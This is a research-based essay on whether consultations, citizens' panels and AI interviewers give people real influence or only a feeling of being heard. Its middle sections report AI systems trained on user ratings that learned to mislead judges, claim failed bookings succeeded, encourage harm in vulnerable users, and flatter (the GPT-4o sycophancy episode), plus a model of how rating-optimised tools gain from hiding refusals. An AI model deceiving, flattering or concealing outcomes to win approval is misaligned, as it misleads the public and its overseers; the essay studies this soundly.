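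An experiment by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse meets several of these conditions. Each participant played a game in which another player divided $20 between the two of them. The other player was secretly working with the researchers and always kept $17. Only some participants could say something before the division. Those who had spoken considered the other player less fair and were less satisfied with the result. The researchers concluded that having a say in such a situation is "not just neutral, it is deleterious".

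This looks like the opposite of Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska's finding that workers were more generous to the decision-maker after having a say. But that decision-maker had nothing to gain from an unequal split, whereas the player with the $17 was visibly taking more for himself.

### When a government ignores a citizens' panel

Governments increasingly ask citizens' panels for advice. In these panels, a few dozen or a few hundred randomly selected people hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. The recommendations are almost never binding, but they are published, so anyone who follows the news can see whether the government adopted them. Two experiments have tested how the wider public reacts when it does not.

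Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, gave 3,102 people in Flanders, Belgium, an invented newspaper article about how the government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. Some read that 50 randomly selected citizens had recommended two measures and that the government had adopted both, one or neither. The government always chose two measures, replacing any it rejected. These articles also said that the government did not have to follow the panel's recommendations. The comparison group read an article that did not mention a panel and said the government had chosen the measures after discussing them internally.

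Respondents rated the fairness of the process from 1 to 7. Compared with having no panel, a panel whose advice the government followed raised the rating by 0.64 points, and a panel whose advice it ignored lowered the rating by the same amount. Willingness to accept the decision rose by 0.45 points when the government followed the advice and fell by 0.53 when it ignored it. Ignoring the panel also lowered trust in the government by about a quarter of a point, while following it did not detectably raise general trust. The results were similar when Van Dijk and Lefevere used a comparison group that read about a broad consultation of experts and interest groups.

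A government that adopted one of the two recommendations also seemed to end up worse off than one that held no consultation, by 0.15 to 0.32 points depending on the question. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory. If it holds, adopting only the convenient proposals is a poor way to win support, at least when people can see the full list.

Ignoring the panel lowered respondents' ratings of how fairly the government had reached its decision, even among those who got the measures they wanted. Van Dijk and Lefevere knew how well the decision suited each person because they had asked everyone beforehand to rank eight transport measures.

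Germann and colleagues asked 1,309 people in Ireland whether the country should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Each person then read about an imaginary decision that went against their own view. For a third of them, the decision involved no citizens' panel. Another third read that a panel had disagreed with them and that the final decision followed its advice. The rest read that a panel had agreed with them but that the final decision overruled it. Within each group, half read that parliament had made the decision and half that voters had made it in a referendum.

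| Effect of a panel, compared with no panel | Belgium (scale of 1 to 7) | Ireland (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, advice followed | +0.64 | +0.96 |
| Fairness, advice ignored | −0.64 | +0.45 |
| Acceptance, advice followed | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| Acceptance, advice ignored | −0.53 | +0.14 (could be chance) |

When the decision-maker followed a panel's advice, fairness ratings rose by 11% of the scale's length in Belgium and 10% in Ireland. When the decision-maker ignored the advice, ratings fell by 11% of the scale's length in Belgium but rose by about 5% in Ireland.

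The Irish figures combine cases decided by parliament with cases decided by referendum, and only the parliamentary cases are comparable with the Belgian ones. When parliament overruled the panel, the estimated gain in fairness shrank to 0.31 points and could have been due to chance. The margin of error includes a slight loss, but not one close to the Belgian loss. Germann and colleagues had expected people to be more forgiving when voters rather than politicians overruled a panel, but found no clear difference.

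The conflict between the experiments is probably real, and the Irish design may explain part of it. All the Irish respondents, including the comparison group, first read that the question could go to a citizens' assembly. When the comparison group then learned that no assembly had been held, they knew the decision-makers had skipped one. The Belgian comparison group was not reminded of that option. MacCoun cites experiments in which having a say made more difference when the people without one had been told they would not get one than when they had heard nothing about it. If the Irish comparison group felt slighted, its ratings would be lower, and even an ignored panel would look good by comparison.

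Expectations may also differ between the countries. By 2022 the Irish state had set up five citizens' assemblies. Some of their proposals, such as those on abortion, became law, while others, such as a fixed term for parliament, were not adopted. People who have seen this may not take a panel as a promise to act on its proposals. Flanders had much less experience of panels, and Van Dijk and Lefevere suggest that the public may see the effort of organising one as a commitment to listen, regardless of its formal terms.

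Both experiments have the usual weaknesses of research with invented news stories. The Belgian volunteer panel had too many older, educated and politically interested men, and the Irish sample had too few people with little education or little interest in politics. Neither experiment tested whether a good explanation would have made the refusal easier to accept, and neither can show how long the effects last.

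### Why ignored input sometimes pleases people

In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's 1990 experiment, students felt more fairly treated when they could comment on a goal that was already final. The Belgians who read about an ignored panel had the opposite reaction. The two situations differ in several ways that suggest when people will notice that nobody has acted on their input.

The students took part themselves, while the Belgians were onlookers. People who speak to a polite listener receive attention and respect whatever the outcome, and they tend to give this a lot of weight afterwards. MacCoun describes research in which people chose procedures by the results they expected before they knew the outcome, but judged them by how they had been treated once they knew it. A newspaper reader gets none of this attention and can judge only by the panel's advice and the government's decision. Still, people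 who take part can also be frustrated, as the players who lost $17 were after speaking for themselves.

A single opinion is also easier to turn down than a panel's recommendation. A resident whose council rejects her idea can suppose, perhaps rightly, that her neighbours wanted something else. That explanation isn't available when a cross-section of the public has heard the experts, weighed the options and agreed on a proposal, so a government that rejects it has to disagree with the panel openly.

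The most important difference between these cases is probably how visible the refusal was. The Belgian respondents read the recommendations and the contrary decision within minutes of each other, and the players in the money game watched someone pocket the $17. By contrast, most of the Vietnamese firms that Malesky and Taussig invited to comment on a safety rule made no suggestion specific enough to use, so the ministry had nothing definite to refuse. Lind's students knew before they spoke that their goal was final, so the experimenter broke no promise.

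This explanation is an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways. A direct test would hold the decision and the consultation constant and vary only whether people see what the public asked for. Outside the laboratory, many people never hear of a panel, and Van Dijk and Lefevere caution that their results apply only to those who do.

If frustration depends on how visible a refusal is, an AI-mediated consultation could reject what thousands of people asked for without causing much frustration. Each of the 4,000 bus passengers talks to the interviewer alone and doesn't know what the others said unless the council publishes a summary. The passengers also have no agreed recommendation to compare with the decision. A satisfaction survey at the end of the interview would reach them before the council had decided anything, so they would have no refusal to notice.

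The Belgian result also suggests that an honest council is at a disadvantage. A council that publishes what residents asked for, says plainly that it will end all six services, and gives its reasons may well get worse ratings than one that thanks everyone warmly and publishes nothing. A system rewarded for high ratings would therefore have an incentive to hide refusals.

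## How a system comes to be optimised for felt legitimacy

An AI system can come to hide refusals without anyone asking it to if the people who build or buy it judge it by how satisfied participants are. A satisfaction score is a *proxy*, an easily measured stand-in for something harder to measure, such as whether the council took the interviews seriously. Proxies tend to become less reliable once people try to raise them. This is Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

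### Training, tuning and buying

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. They teach it to predict the next word in a large amount of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and finally adjust it to give answers that people prefer. In the best-known version of the last stage, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second AI system called a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to score well with the reward model. A company that sells AI interviewers could do this with its own participants, for example by asking bus passengers to rate their interviews out of seven and training the next version to get high ratings.

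The company could also change only the language model's instructions. Suppose it tries two openings on the bus passengers. In one, the interviewer explains that the council has very little money and will probably end most of the services. In the other, the interviewer says how much the council is looking forward to learning from the passengers' experience. If the blunt opening averages 5.8 and the warm one 6.4, the company will keep the warm one.

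A council that only buys a finished product can have the same effect. If it picks the supplier with the happiest participants, suppliers whose interviewers give people bad news will lose contracts. They will either copy the winner or leave the market.

In these examples, the company wants a pleasant interview and the council wants value for money. Nobody wants to deceive the passengers. The company and the council probably don't realise that their choices have favoured a system that doesn't mention the budget.

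### What evaluators and buyers look for

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, describe in detail how they evaluated an AI-mediated process. They asked Americans to help write rules for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Each topic involved at least 1,500 people in three online dialogues. The first group gave their views, which GPT-4 helped turn into a draft policy. The second group commented on a later draft, and the third voted on the finished text. At the end, everyone said how far they agreed with three statements.

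| Statement | Gave views | Commented on draft | Voted on final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This experience was enjoyable or meaningful." | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| "I would trust this process to create a policy" that reflects informed public consensus | 69% | 76% | 82% |
| "I believe my contributions will find their way to the appropriate place" within the finished policy | 78% | 77% | 82% |

These statements are about feelings and expectations, since the organisers had not yet used the contributions. Just before responding to them, people who had commented on a draft read that the organisers would refine the policy "based on your feedback". These participants were therefore told that they had influence before they were asked whether they believed it.

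Scores were highest in the third dialogue, where the text was already final. These participants may simply have enjoyed reading a finished policy that most of them supported. But a developer who used the scores to choose a format would repeat the one that gave people the least influence over the wording.

As well as these scores, Konya and colleagues measured public support for the finished policies, which was 75% to 81%. Their software also matched each draft clause to the participant's answer that best justified it. This matching is a step towards showing that participants really influenced the policies, but it takes longer to read than a satisfaction score.

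Buyers' motives are harder to find out, because few buyers explain them in public. For *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation*, Guridi, Cheyre and Yang (2024) interviewed seven politicians from Chile and 13 career officials from Chile and Uruguay about software that analyses citizens' comments. The politicians and the officials gave very different reasons for using it.

| Reason | Politicians | Officials |
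|---|---|---|
| Increasing legitimacy | 100% | 23% |
| Managing power | 86% | 0% |
| Increasing efficiency | 29% | 85% |
| Reducing workload | 14% | 100% |

One politician said authorities would adopt the technology because "it has a certain glamour and attractiveness", and an official called it "an element of marketing". Another politician described a consultation during the pandemic, when prominent critics were attacking everything the government proposed. The government collected comments from a much wider group, analysed them with software and based its reopening plan on them. The politician valued this because "we had more legitimate voices supporting our policy".

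Concern for legitimacy can also lead people to reject a tool. In a large consultation on education, politicians rejected the software because they expected the teachers' unions to object to it. To appear more legitimate, they instead consulted fewer people and asked less specific questions, and they learned less as a result.

The percentages are rough because they are based on only seven politicians, and Guridi and colleagues found their first interviewees through one researcher's contacts in government. Participants' satisfaction is not among the reasons or safeguards they list. Five of the politicians did mention the supplier's reputation, which good satisfaction scores could improve. But five also wanted outsiders to be able to replicate the analysis, which would make a misleading tool harder to sell.

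### An illustrative formula

A simple formula shows how a wish for felt legitimacy can affect both the AI system and the council. Nobody has fitted it to data, and it only illustrates the incentives:

L = a·s + b·r − c·p·(1 − r)

L is felt legitimacy, measured as the gain in fairness ratings over not consulting anyone. The other quantities run from 0 to 1:

- s is how respectfully the process treats people.
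- r is how far the decision responds to them.
- p is the chance that they learn nothing changed.

The weights a, b and c set how much people care about good treatment, a real response, and discovering that they were ignored.

The council controls its responsiveness, r. Each unit of r adds b to felt legitimacy because people are pleased with the response, and a further c·p because there is less refusal for people to discover and resent. If a unit costs the council k, raising r is worthwhile only when b + c·p is greater than k.

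The AI system controls s and part of p. Treating people better raises L whatever the council decides. Making a refusal harder to notice raises L by up to c·(1 − r), so a system optimised for L can gain most from concealment when the council ignored everyone, and nothing when it responded fully. Concealment also lowers b + c·p, which gives the council less reason to respond next time.

The goal-setting experiment with students gives rough values for two of the weights, 0.72 for a and 0.55 for b. Let r be the share of the six bus services that the council keeps because of what passengers said. Suppose the council gives everyone an attentive AI interview (s = 1), ends all six services (r = 0), and nobody learns that the interviews changed nothing (p = 0). Felt legitimacy is then 0.72, compared with 1.27 if the council had kept all six (r = 1), so good treatment alone produces 57% of the possible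 gain. A council that kept every service after a curt online form (s = 0) would get only 0.55.

The same experiment cannot be used to estimate c, because the students knew before they commented that their goal was final, so they could not later discover that their comments had been refused. If knowing this annoyed them, the true value of a is above 0.72 and that of b is below 0.55. c has to be estimated from the experiments on ignored citizens' panels, which had different results. In the Belgian experiment, fairness fell by 0.64 on a scale of 1 to 7, equivalent to about 0.43 on a scale of 1 to 5, while in the Irish experiment there was no clear loss.

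This example sets c at 0.4, near the top of that range, and assumes the council would give up 0.8 points of felt legitimacy to avoid paying for the six services. The table shows felt legitimacy minus this cost.

| | Passengers likely to find out (p = 0.9) | Passengers unlikely to find out (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all six services | 1.27 − 0.80 = 0.47 | 1.27 − 0.80 = 0.47 |
| End all six services | 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 | 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64 |

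The council does better by keeping the buses if the probability p that passengers will find out is above 0.625, and by ending them if it is below. Concealment makes a difference only when granting a request costs between 0.55 and 0.95, because with these weights the council would grant cheaper requests and refuse more expensive ones anyway.

Passengers will notice that the buses have gone, but they cannot tell whether any argument could have kept them running. A skilful reply can make this even less clear. It might describe a Friday service as a response to their comments when the council had always meant to keep it. A survey at the end of the interview can produce a high score without any concealment, because the score depends only on how the interviewer treated people and what it led them to expect.

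The formula leaves out most of the good reasons a council has to listen, such as wanting to make the right decision or fearing an election or a court case. It also counts only the services saved, so it is unfair to a council that read every interview but could not find the money. Participants who judge the council by results may be unfair to it in the same way.

### What happens when people's approval is the target

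Most research on whether AI systems drift towards pleasing people concerns chatbots and other assistants. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how a proxy fails as optimisation continues. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised language models against the smaller models, the large model's scores rose at first and then fell, even though the smaller models' scores kept rising. This is called *overoptimisation*. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that others have found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no reward model.

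Overoptimisation can occur without training. Gao and colleagues also had the language model write many answers to the same question and kept the one that the imitation scored highest. The true score followed the formula d·(α − β·d), where d measures how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines.

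Tuning and buying are also forms of selection, but usually much weaker ones. Keeping the best of five answers gives a d of about 0.9, while the researchers went as far as the best of 60,000, where d is about 3.2. The comparison is loose because rival products are not random answers from one language model. A council that picks the most popular of five interviewers may well get a better one, but the improvement should be smaller than the scores suggest. If quality and luck contribute equally to the differences between scores, about half of the winner's lead will be luck.

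That experiment involved no people, so it could not show whether optimisation fools them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with language models that answered questions about long passages or wrote computer programs. They trained the models to score well on reward signals that imitated human judgement, then asked people to judge whether each answer or program was correct. People had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and earned more if they were right.

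After training, people approved of the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, and from 30% to 48% for programs. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, with invented statistics, selective quotation and more consistent arguments. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people much less. This suggests that the imitation of human judgement caused the problem, rather than training as such. A resident reading a council's reply is in a weaker position than these judges, who had the passage in front of them or could run the program.

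Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to the problem of hidden refusals in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One of its tasks was to book tickets, and some bookings failed. Users could not see a failure for themselves, but those who were told about it tended to give a thumbs-down. The assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, to talk them out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. An AI tool that drafts a council's replies would be in much the same position if residents rated its letters, because it would have information about refusals that residents might not have.

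In another test, the assistant acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged only them. An auditor who read a random sample of its conversations would probably have found nothing wrong. The researchers tried removing bad conversations from the training data, which sometimes helped but at other times led to subtler manipulation. Since another language model played the users, these results show what such training can produce, but not how often real people would reward harmful encouragement.

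A widely used product has had a milder version of the problem. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout because of its *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. The updated model had encouraged users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because it made the changes at the same time, it could not say how much the ratings contributed.

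OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it, even though some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company recognised the problem within days. A council with 4,000 interviews and no earlier version to compare them with might never notice a similar problem.

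### Where flattery comes from

People tend to like sycophantic systems, which gives buyers a reason to prefer them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

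*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on people's preferences makes a language model more sycophantic. When a user is mistaken, some of the model's possible answers agree with the mistake and others correct it. Mild optimisation makes agreement more common if the agreeing answers score higher on average, and less common if the corrections do. The researchers then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of questions. The agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers repeatedly selected the highest-scoring answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

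Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that training produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own questions, because they are likely to believe any mistake their question contains. If they are right, consultations are especially prone to sycophancy, because each participant rates a conversation about her own opinions.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much people's preferences are to blame for sycophancy. The researchers measured sycophancy after each training stage in three language models whose developers had published every stage. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The researchers blame developers' choice of training data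 more than the people who rate answers.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even models trained only to predict text gave way to a wrong claim in the question, especially if it came from a professor. But these models mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason, while every version with further training dropped correct answers more often.

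The two studies conflict on that last point. Yang and colleagues found that text-prediction models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers under pressure. But they used increasingly strong rebuttals, some with citations, while Yao and colleagues used only "I don't think that's right." A model may resist one kind of pressure and give in to the other.

The dispute affects what a consultation company can do about flattery. If ratings cause most of it, the company can avoid the problem by not training on ratings. If much of it comes from earlier stages, an interviewer built on an ordinary language model may flatter residents before anyone has collected satisfaction scores.

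### The missing consultation case

None of these AI systems ran a public consultation, and no consultation system is known to have learned from participants' ratings. The closest cases, described in a later section, are experimental AI systems that researchers trained to write summaries participants would endorse. The evidence differs for training, tuning and buying a system.

| | Chatbots and other assistants | Consultation systems |
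|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | OpenAI did it, and experiments show that it can produce deception | No known case |
| Tuning by satisfaction | OpenAI released an update partly because test users liked it | Organisers collect such scores, but nobody has documented choosing a design by them |
| Buying by satisfaction | People are readier to return to a flattering chatbot | Politicians want tools that increase legitimacy, but nobody has documented choosing by satisfaction scores |

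Training on ratings is probably rare in consultations, for practical reasons. It needs a lot of data: Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Few councils could collect that many, though a company with hundreds of clients might. The officials who use the tools mostly want to save time, so they have more reason to choose a tool that summarises responses quickly than one that is pleasant to talk to. Some tools, such as the UK government's Consult, never talk to the public, so there are no conversations for participants to rate.

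Tuning is much easier to imagine, because it takes two sets of instructions and a survey that many organisers already run, and the people doing it would regard it as ordinary product improvement. Its use in consultations is still an inference. Outsiders would have trouble checking, because suppliers seldom have a reason to publish which version they rejected. One official told Guridi and colleagues that suppliers will not open their code, and that requiring it would probably raise costs and drive some away.

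## AI interviewers and tools that make people feel heard

A company that wanted better ratings from bus passengers would need to know what makes people feel heard. Researchers who hope to rebuild trust in public decisions are studying the same question and publishing their methods. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one AI interviewer in unusual detail.

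### How an AI interviewer works

The researchers' AI interviewer talks with people by voice for about 45 minutes and follows a script of 15 questions about their lives, their work and three employment policies. After a person is silent for more than four seconds, one program transcribes the answer, a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o) writes the next question, and another program speaks it. They collected more than 90 interviews in two days.

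Each scripted question comes with an instruction for the language model, hidden from the participant. For the question about the person's job, the model is instructed to be curious but respectful and find out what they like and dislike about it. It asks follow-up questions until the allotted time runs out or three exchanges have passed, then moves on. The script keeps the interviews comparable and discourages the model from giving opinions, but the instructions can still steer a conversation. For instance, if someone has no concerns about a $30 minimum wage, the model may mention higher prices or fewer jobs as possible concerns.

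Parts of the script seem better suited to building rapport than to learning about policy. The second question is about someone who has had a big impact on the person's life, and the script tells the model to encourage "storytelling and emotional depth". The model may also ask what the person would tell a lawmaker or an employer, which could suggest that someone powerful will hear the answer. Fulay and colleagues had a good reason to collect life stories, because they wanted participants to get to know one another through them. But a council that had already signed its bus contract could ask the same questions just to improve its ratings.

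Participants can also open their own profile, which contains a short biography written by AI, excerpts from the transcript and recordings of their voice. They can see what others will learn about them and correct the software's estimate of where they stand on each policy.

Fulay and colleagues tested the interview as a whole, so they can't say whether the voice, the follow-up questions or simply 45 minutes of attention matters most. Apparent effort may be part of the explanation. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked 196 students to imagine painful events, such as a father's death, and to choose between a caring reply from a person and one from AI. Students felt more heard when they thought the responder had tried harder. They also thought the AI had tried harder than the research assistants who wrote the human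 replies. The students rated effort and feeling heard together, so one rating may have influenced the other. But an AI interviewer can ask 4,000 passengers about the details of their late shifts at little cost, and each of them may take this as a sign that the council has made an effort.

### An experiment in which everyone lost

Fulay and colleagues tried their system on 181 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half gave an interview and came back about a week later to vote on three proposals. The other half voted without an interview. The proposals were to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, to use race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and to give strong priority to domestic job applicants over foreign ones.

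About half of each group also used a display of other people's experiences before learning the result. It showed the interviewees as figures on a chart, arranged by the software's estimate of their support for the proposal. Participants had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high support, and could then explore more. On average, they listened to about six minutes of recordings.

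Every participant lost all three votes, because the researchers set each result to contradict the person's own vote. Supporters of a $30 minimum wage were told that the proposal had failed, and opponents were told that it had passed. The researchers then showed each person a selection of real profiles that leaned towards the stated result. For the $30 wage, the profiles shown to supporters had an average predicted support of 41 out of 100, while those shown to opponents averaged 63. The researchers selected profiles instead of altering the scores because they thought people would distrust a score that didn't fit what the interviewee had said.

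The table compares each group with the people who only voted. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary between people. The last column adds the separate effects of the two tools and the adjustment for using them together.

| | Interview only | Display only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Trust in the process | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
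| Understanding of the decision | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The interview clearly made people feel more heard, but its effects on the other three outcomes could be due to chance. The display clearly raised trust and understanding, with weaker evidence that it raised the other two outcomes. Neither tool detectably changed what people thought of the policies themselves.

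The score for feeling heard averages three survey questions that are only loosely related, so the separate answers are more informative. The interview raised agreement with "I felt heard during this process" by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale. Agreement that "my input was valuable" rose by 0.6 points, which could be chance, and interviewees were no more likely to think that the proposals reflected their views. The display raised the sense of having given valuable input by 1.0 point but hardly affected whether people felt heard. The interview therefore mainly increased felt voice, and the display mainly increased something close to felt influence, although nobody's input actually affected the result.

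People completed this survey after losing three votes in a row. A pleasant interview can evidently leave people feeling heard even when they already know the decision went against them. Timing may therefore matter less to whether people feel heard than the previous sections assumed. They expected a council to get its best ratings by asking people before it announced anything.

More troubling, the display raised agreement with the statement "I understood how the proposal decisions were made" by 1.1 points. The researchers had made the decisions by reversing each person's vote, so anyone who agreed with the statement was mistaken.

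### Why the interview weakened the display

The display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had only voted, but by about 0.18 among those who had also given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse when they lost. If they are right, this is a form of the frustration effect, and a consulting body takes a risk when it interviews people at length and then decides against them.

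The researchers also recruited the two halves of the sample differently, inviting the interviewees back for the vote but finding new people for the comparison. Everyone in the interviewed half had agreed to a long recorded conversation and then returned, which patient or sociable people are more likely to do. This makes the effects of the interview less certain than those of the display.

In follow-up conversations with 22 participants, one person who had given an interview but had not seen the display said, "I did feel heard... I really did". Another in the same group correctly suspected that the process was "rigged". A participant who had used both tools said they had wondered whether the vote percentages were real. Hearing their own recording persuaded them that the profiles came from genuine participants. The profiles did, but the researchers had picked them to fit the result, so the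 recording made a misleading display more convincing to this person. Playing back people's own words seems to have added little to the feeling of being heard, since interviewees who also used the display scored only about a quarter of a point higher on that question.

Others were harder to satisfy. One wanted a guarantee that a minimum number of voters would see each profile. Another objected that a majority doesn't justify a policy, because it doesn't show whether the policy would be good for business. Someone who had only voted said that learning the percentages would have made the result more believable.

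The researchers wanted to strengthen what political scientists call *losers' consent*, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. This is a respectable aim, and it is why they put every participant on the losing side.

But in the same design, participants' input could not change the outcome, as when Lind, Kanfer and Earley let students comment on a goal that was already final. Participants' trust still rose, which was reasonable because they thought they had lost a fair vote and the display gave them evidence of one. A council could mislead people in the same way by choosing which genuine interviews to publish. Nobody has shown that a council has done so.

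Trust rose in the experiment even though no group had votes that counted, so a rise in trust is poor evidence of influence. For the same reason, the results can't show whether real influence would have raised trust further.

### Feeling heard without speaking

People can also feel more heard without saying anything. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces VoicesView, a tool that searches recordings of city council meetings in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Seattle. A user picks an issue, such as housing, and the tool finds ten public comments about it. A language model summarises the comments and links each claim in the summary to the original comment, which the user can read or watch on video.

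In the study, 72 residents filled in a survey, used VoicesView for a median of about seven minutes, and received a second survey two days later.

| Share who agreed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| My voice is heard in local government decisions | 28% | 46% |
| Public commenters advocate for issues I care about | 49% | 62% |
| Public commenters can influence the council | 49% | 51% |

Belief in the commenters' influence barely changed. Thirteen people's ratings rose, 13 people's fell, and the average went from 3.26 to 3.25 out of 5. Yan and colleagues had expected this, because VoicesView does not show how the council voted or why. The lack of change also makes the rise in felt voice a little more credible. If people had just become more positive about everything, this belief should have risen too.

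However, the study had no control group. All 72 people used the tool, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answers anyway. Some may have felt more heard because university researchers had paid them $20 and taken an interest in their views. The survey itself could also have affected the answers. The share of people who knew their city's rules on public comment rose from 53% to 74%, which Yan and colleagues present as a benefit of VoicesView. But the first survey told everyone the correct answer as soon as they had responded, so some of them may just have remembered it.

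The wording of the questions also blurs the contrast between voice and influence. The voice question mentions government decisions, so people who agreed may have been thinking partly of influence. The influence question is about the people who speak at meetings, not the person answering. Fulay and colleagues' survey gives clearer evidence that people's sense of having a voice can differ from their sense of having influence, because its questions were about respondents' own part in the process.

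Yan and colleagues suggest that people feel heard when they see others raise concerns they share, much as they do when they speak for themselves. That would be reasonable up to a point. A bus passenger who finds that three neighbours have already made her point about late shifts knows that the council received her argument, but not whether it had any effect. When the researchers asked participants what a future tool should offer, 14 wanted information about the council's decisions and follow-through, and one wrote, "I want to know if public opinion shaped decisions."

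### When people know that the listener is a machine

The people in these studies knew that they were using AI, and this knowledge can reduce the effect. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a difficult situation in their lives. Each participant then received a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers varied the label separately from the true source, so some people read an AI reply labeled as human and others read a human reply labeled as AI. The researchers were interested in loneliness rather than politics, according to USC Marshall, the business school where they worked.

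*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard when a reply was labeled as AI. With accurate labels, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by either source.

Later research mostly confirms the effect of the label. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 people. Participants rated the same kind of AI-written message as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written it. Ratings fell even when participants suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human had used AI.

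Two studies from 2026 suggest that the label matters less than this. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated advice for a friend facing a break-up. AI-written advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even when correctly labelled, it scored higher than correctly labelled human advice, which scored 3.64. However, the participants were judging advice for a hypothetical friend, and people who have just described their own troubles may care more about who is listening.

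The students in Wenger and colleagues' experiment did receive replies addressed to themselves, although the events were imaginary. Even with accurate labels, the AI's replies made them feel more heard than the human replies did, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.21 points in another experiment, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders or from writers whom raters had judged highly empathic. Yet the same students chose the human reply 58% of the time in the first experiment and 62% in the second, so people may avoid an AI listener even if they would like its replies.

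### Whether distrust of AI is a safeguard

If people discount what an AI says, a consulting body should find it harder to win them over with a warm AI interviewer. Many people say they would rather avoid AI in politics. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 Germans about online discussions in which either AI tools or human moderators did jobs such as summarising contributions and checking facts. Each person read six descriptions, three with AI and three with humans.

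| | Human moderators | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected good quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this difference the *AI penalty*. Of the people who at least once showed no interest in an AI-run discussion, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred human contact. The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky, and smaller among those who expected it to benefit society or thought it could develop a personality or a sense of humour. General attitudes to technology made no difference to the penalty.

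None of the respondents used an AI system, so the experiment measures first impressions. Those could change with experience, as Wenger and colleagues' results suggest. But first impressions determine who turns up, which limits their value as a safeguard. If the bus consultation loses the residents who distrust AI, the survey at the end of the interview will never reach them. The people who remain will be those most comfortable with the interviewer, so the council's average rating could rise even as it loses participants.

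People who do take part may not mind much that the interviewer is an AI. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, interviewees felt far more heard than people who had only voted, even though they knew they were talking to AI. Many found it easier than talking to a person who might judge them, while others missed a human's understanding of emotion. The experiment had no human interviewers, so it can't show whether people would have felt even more heard by one.

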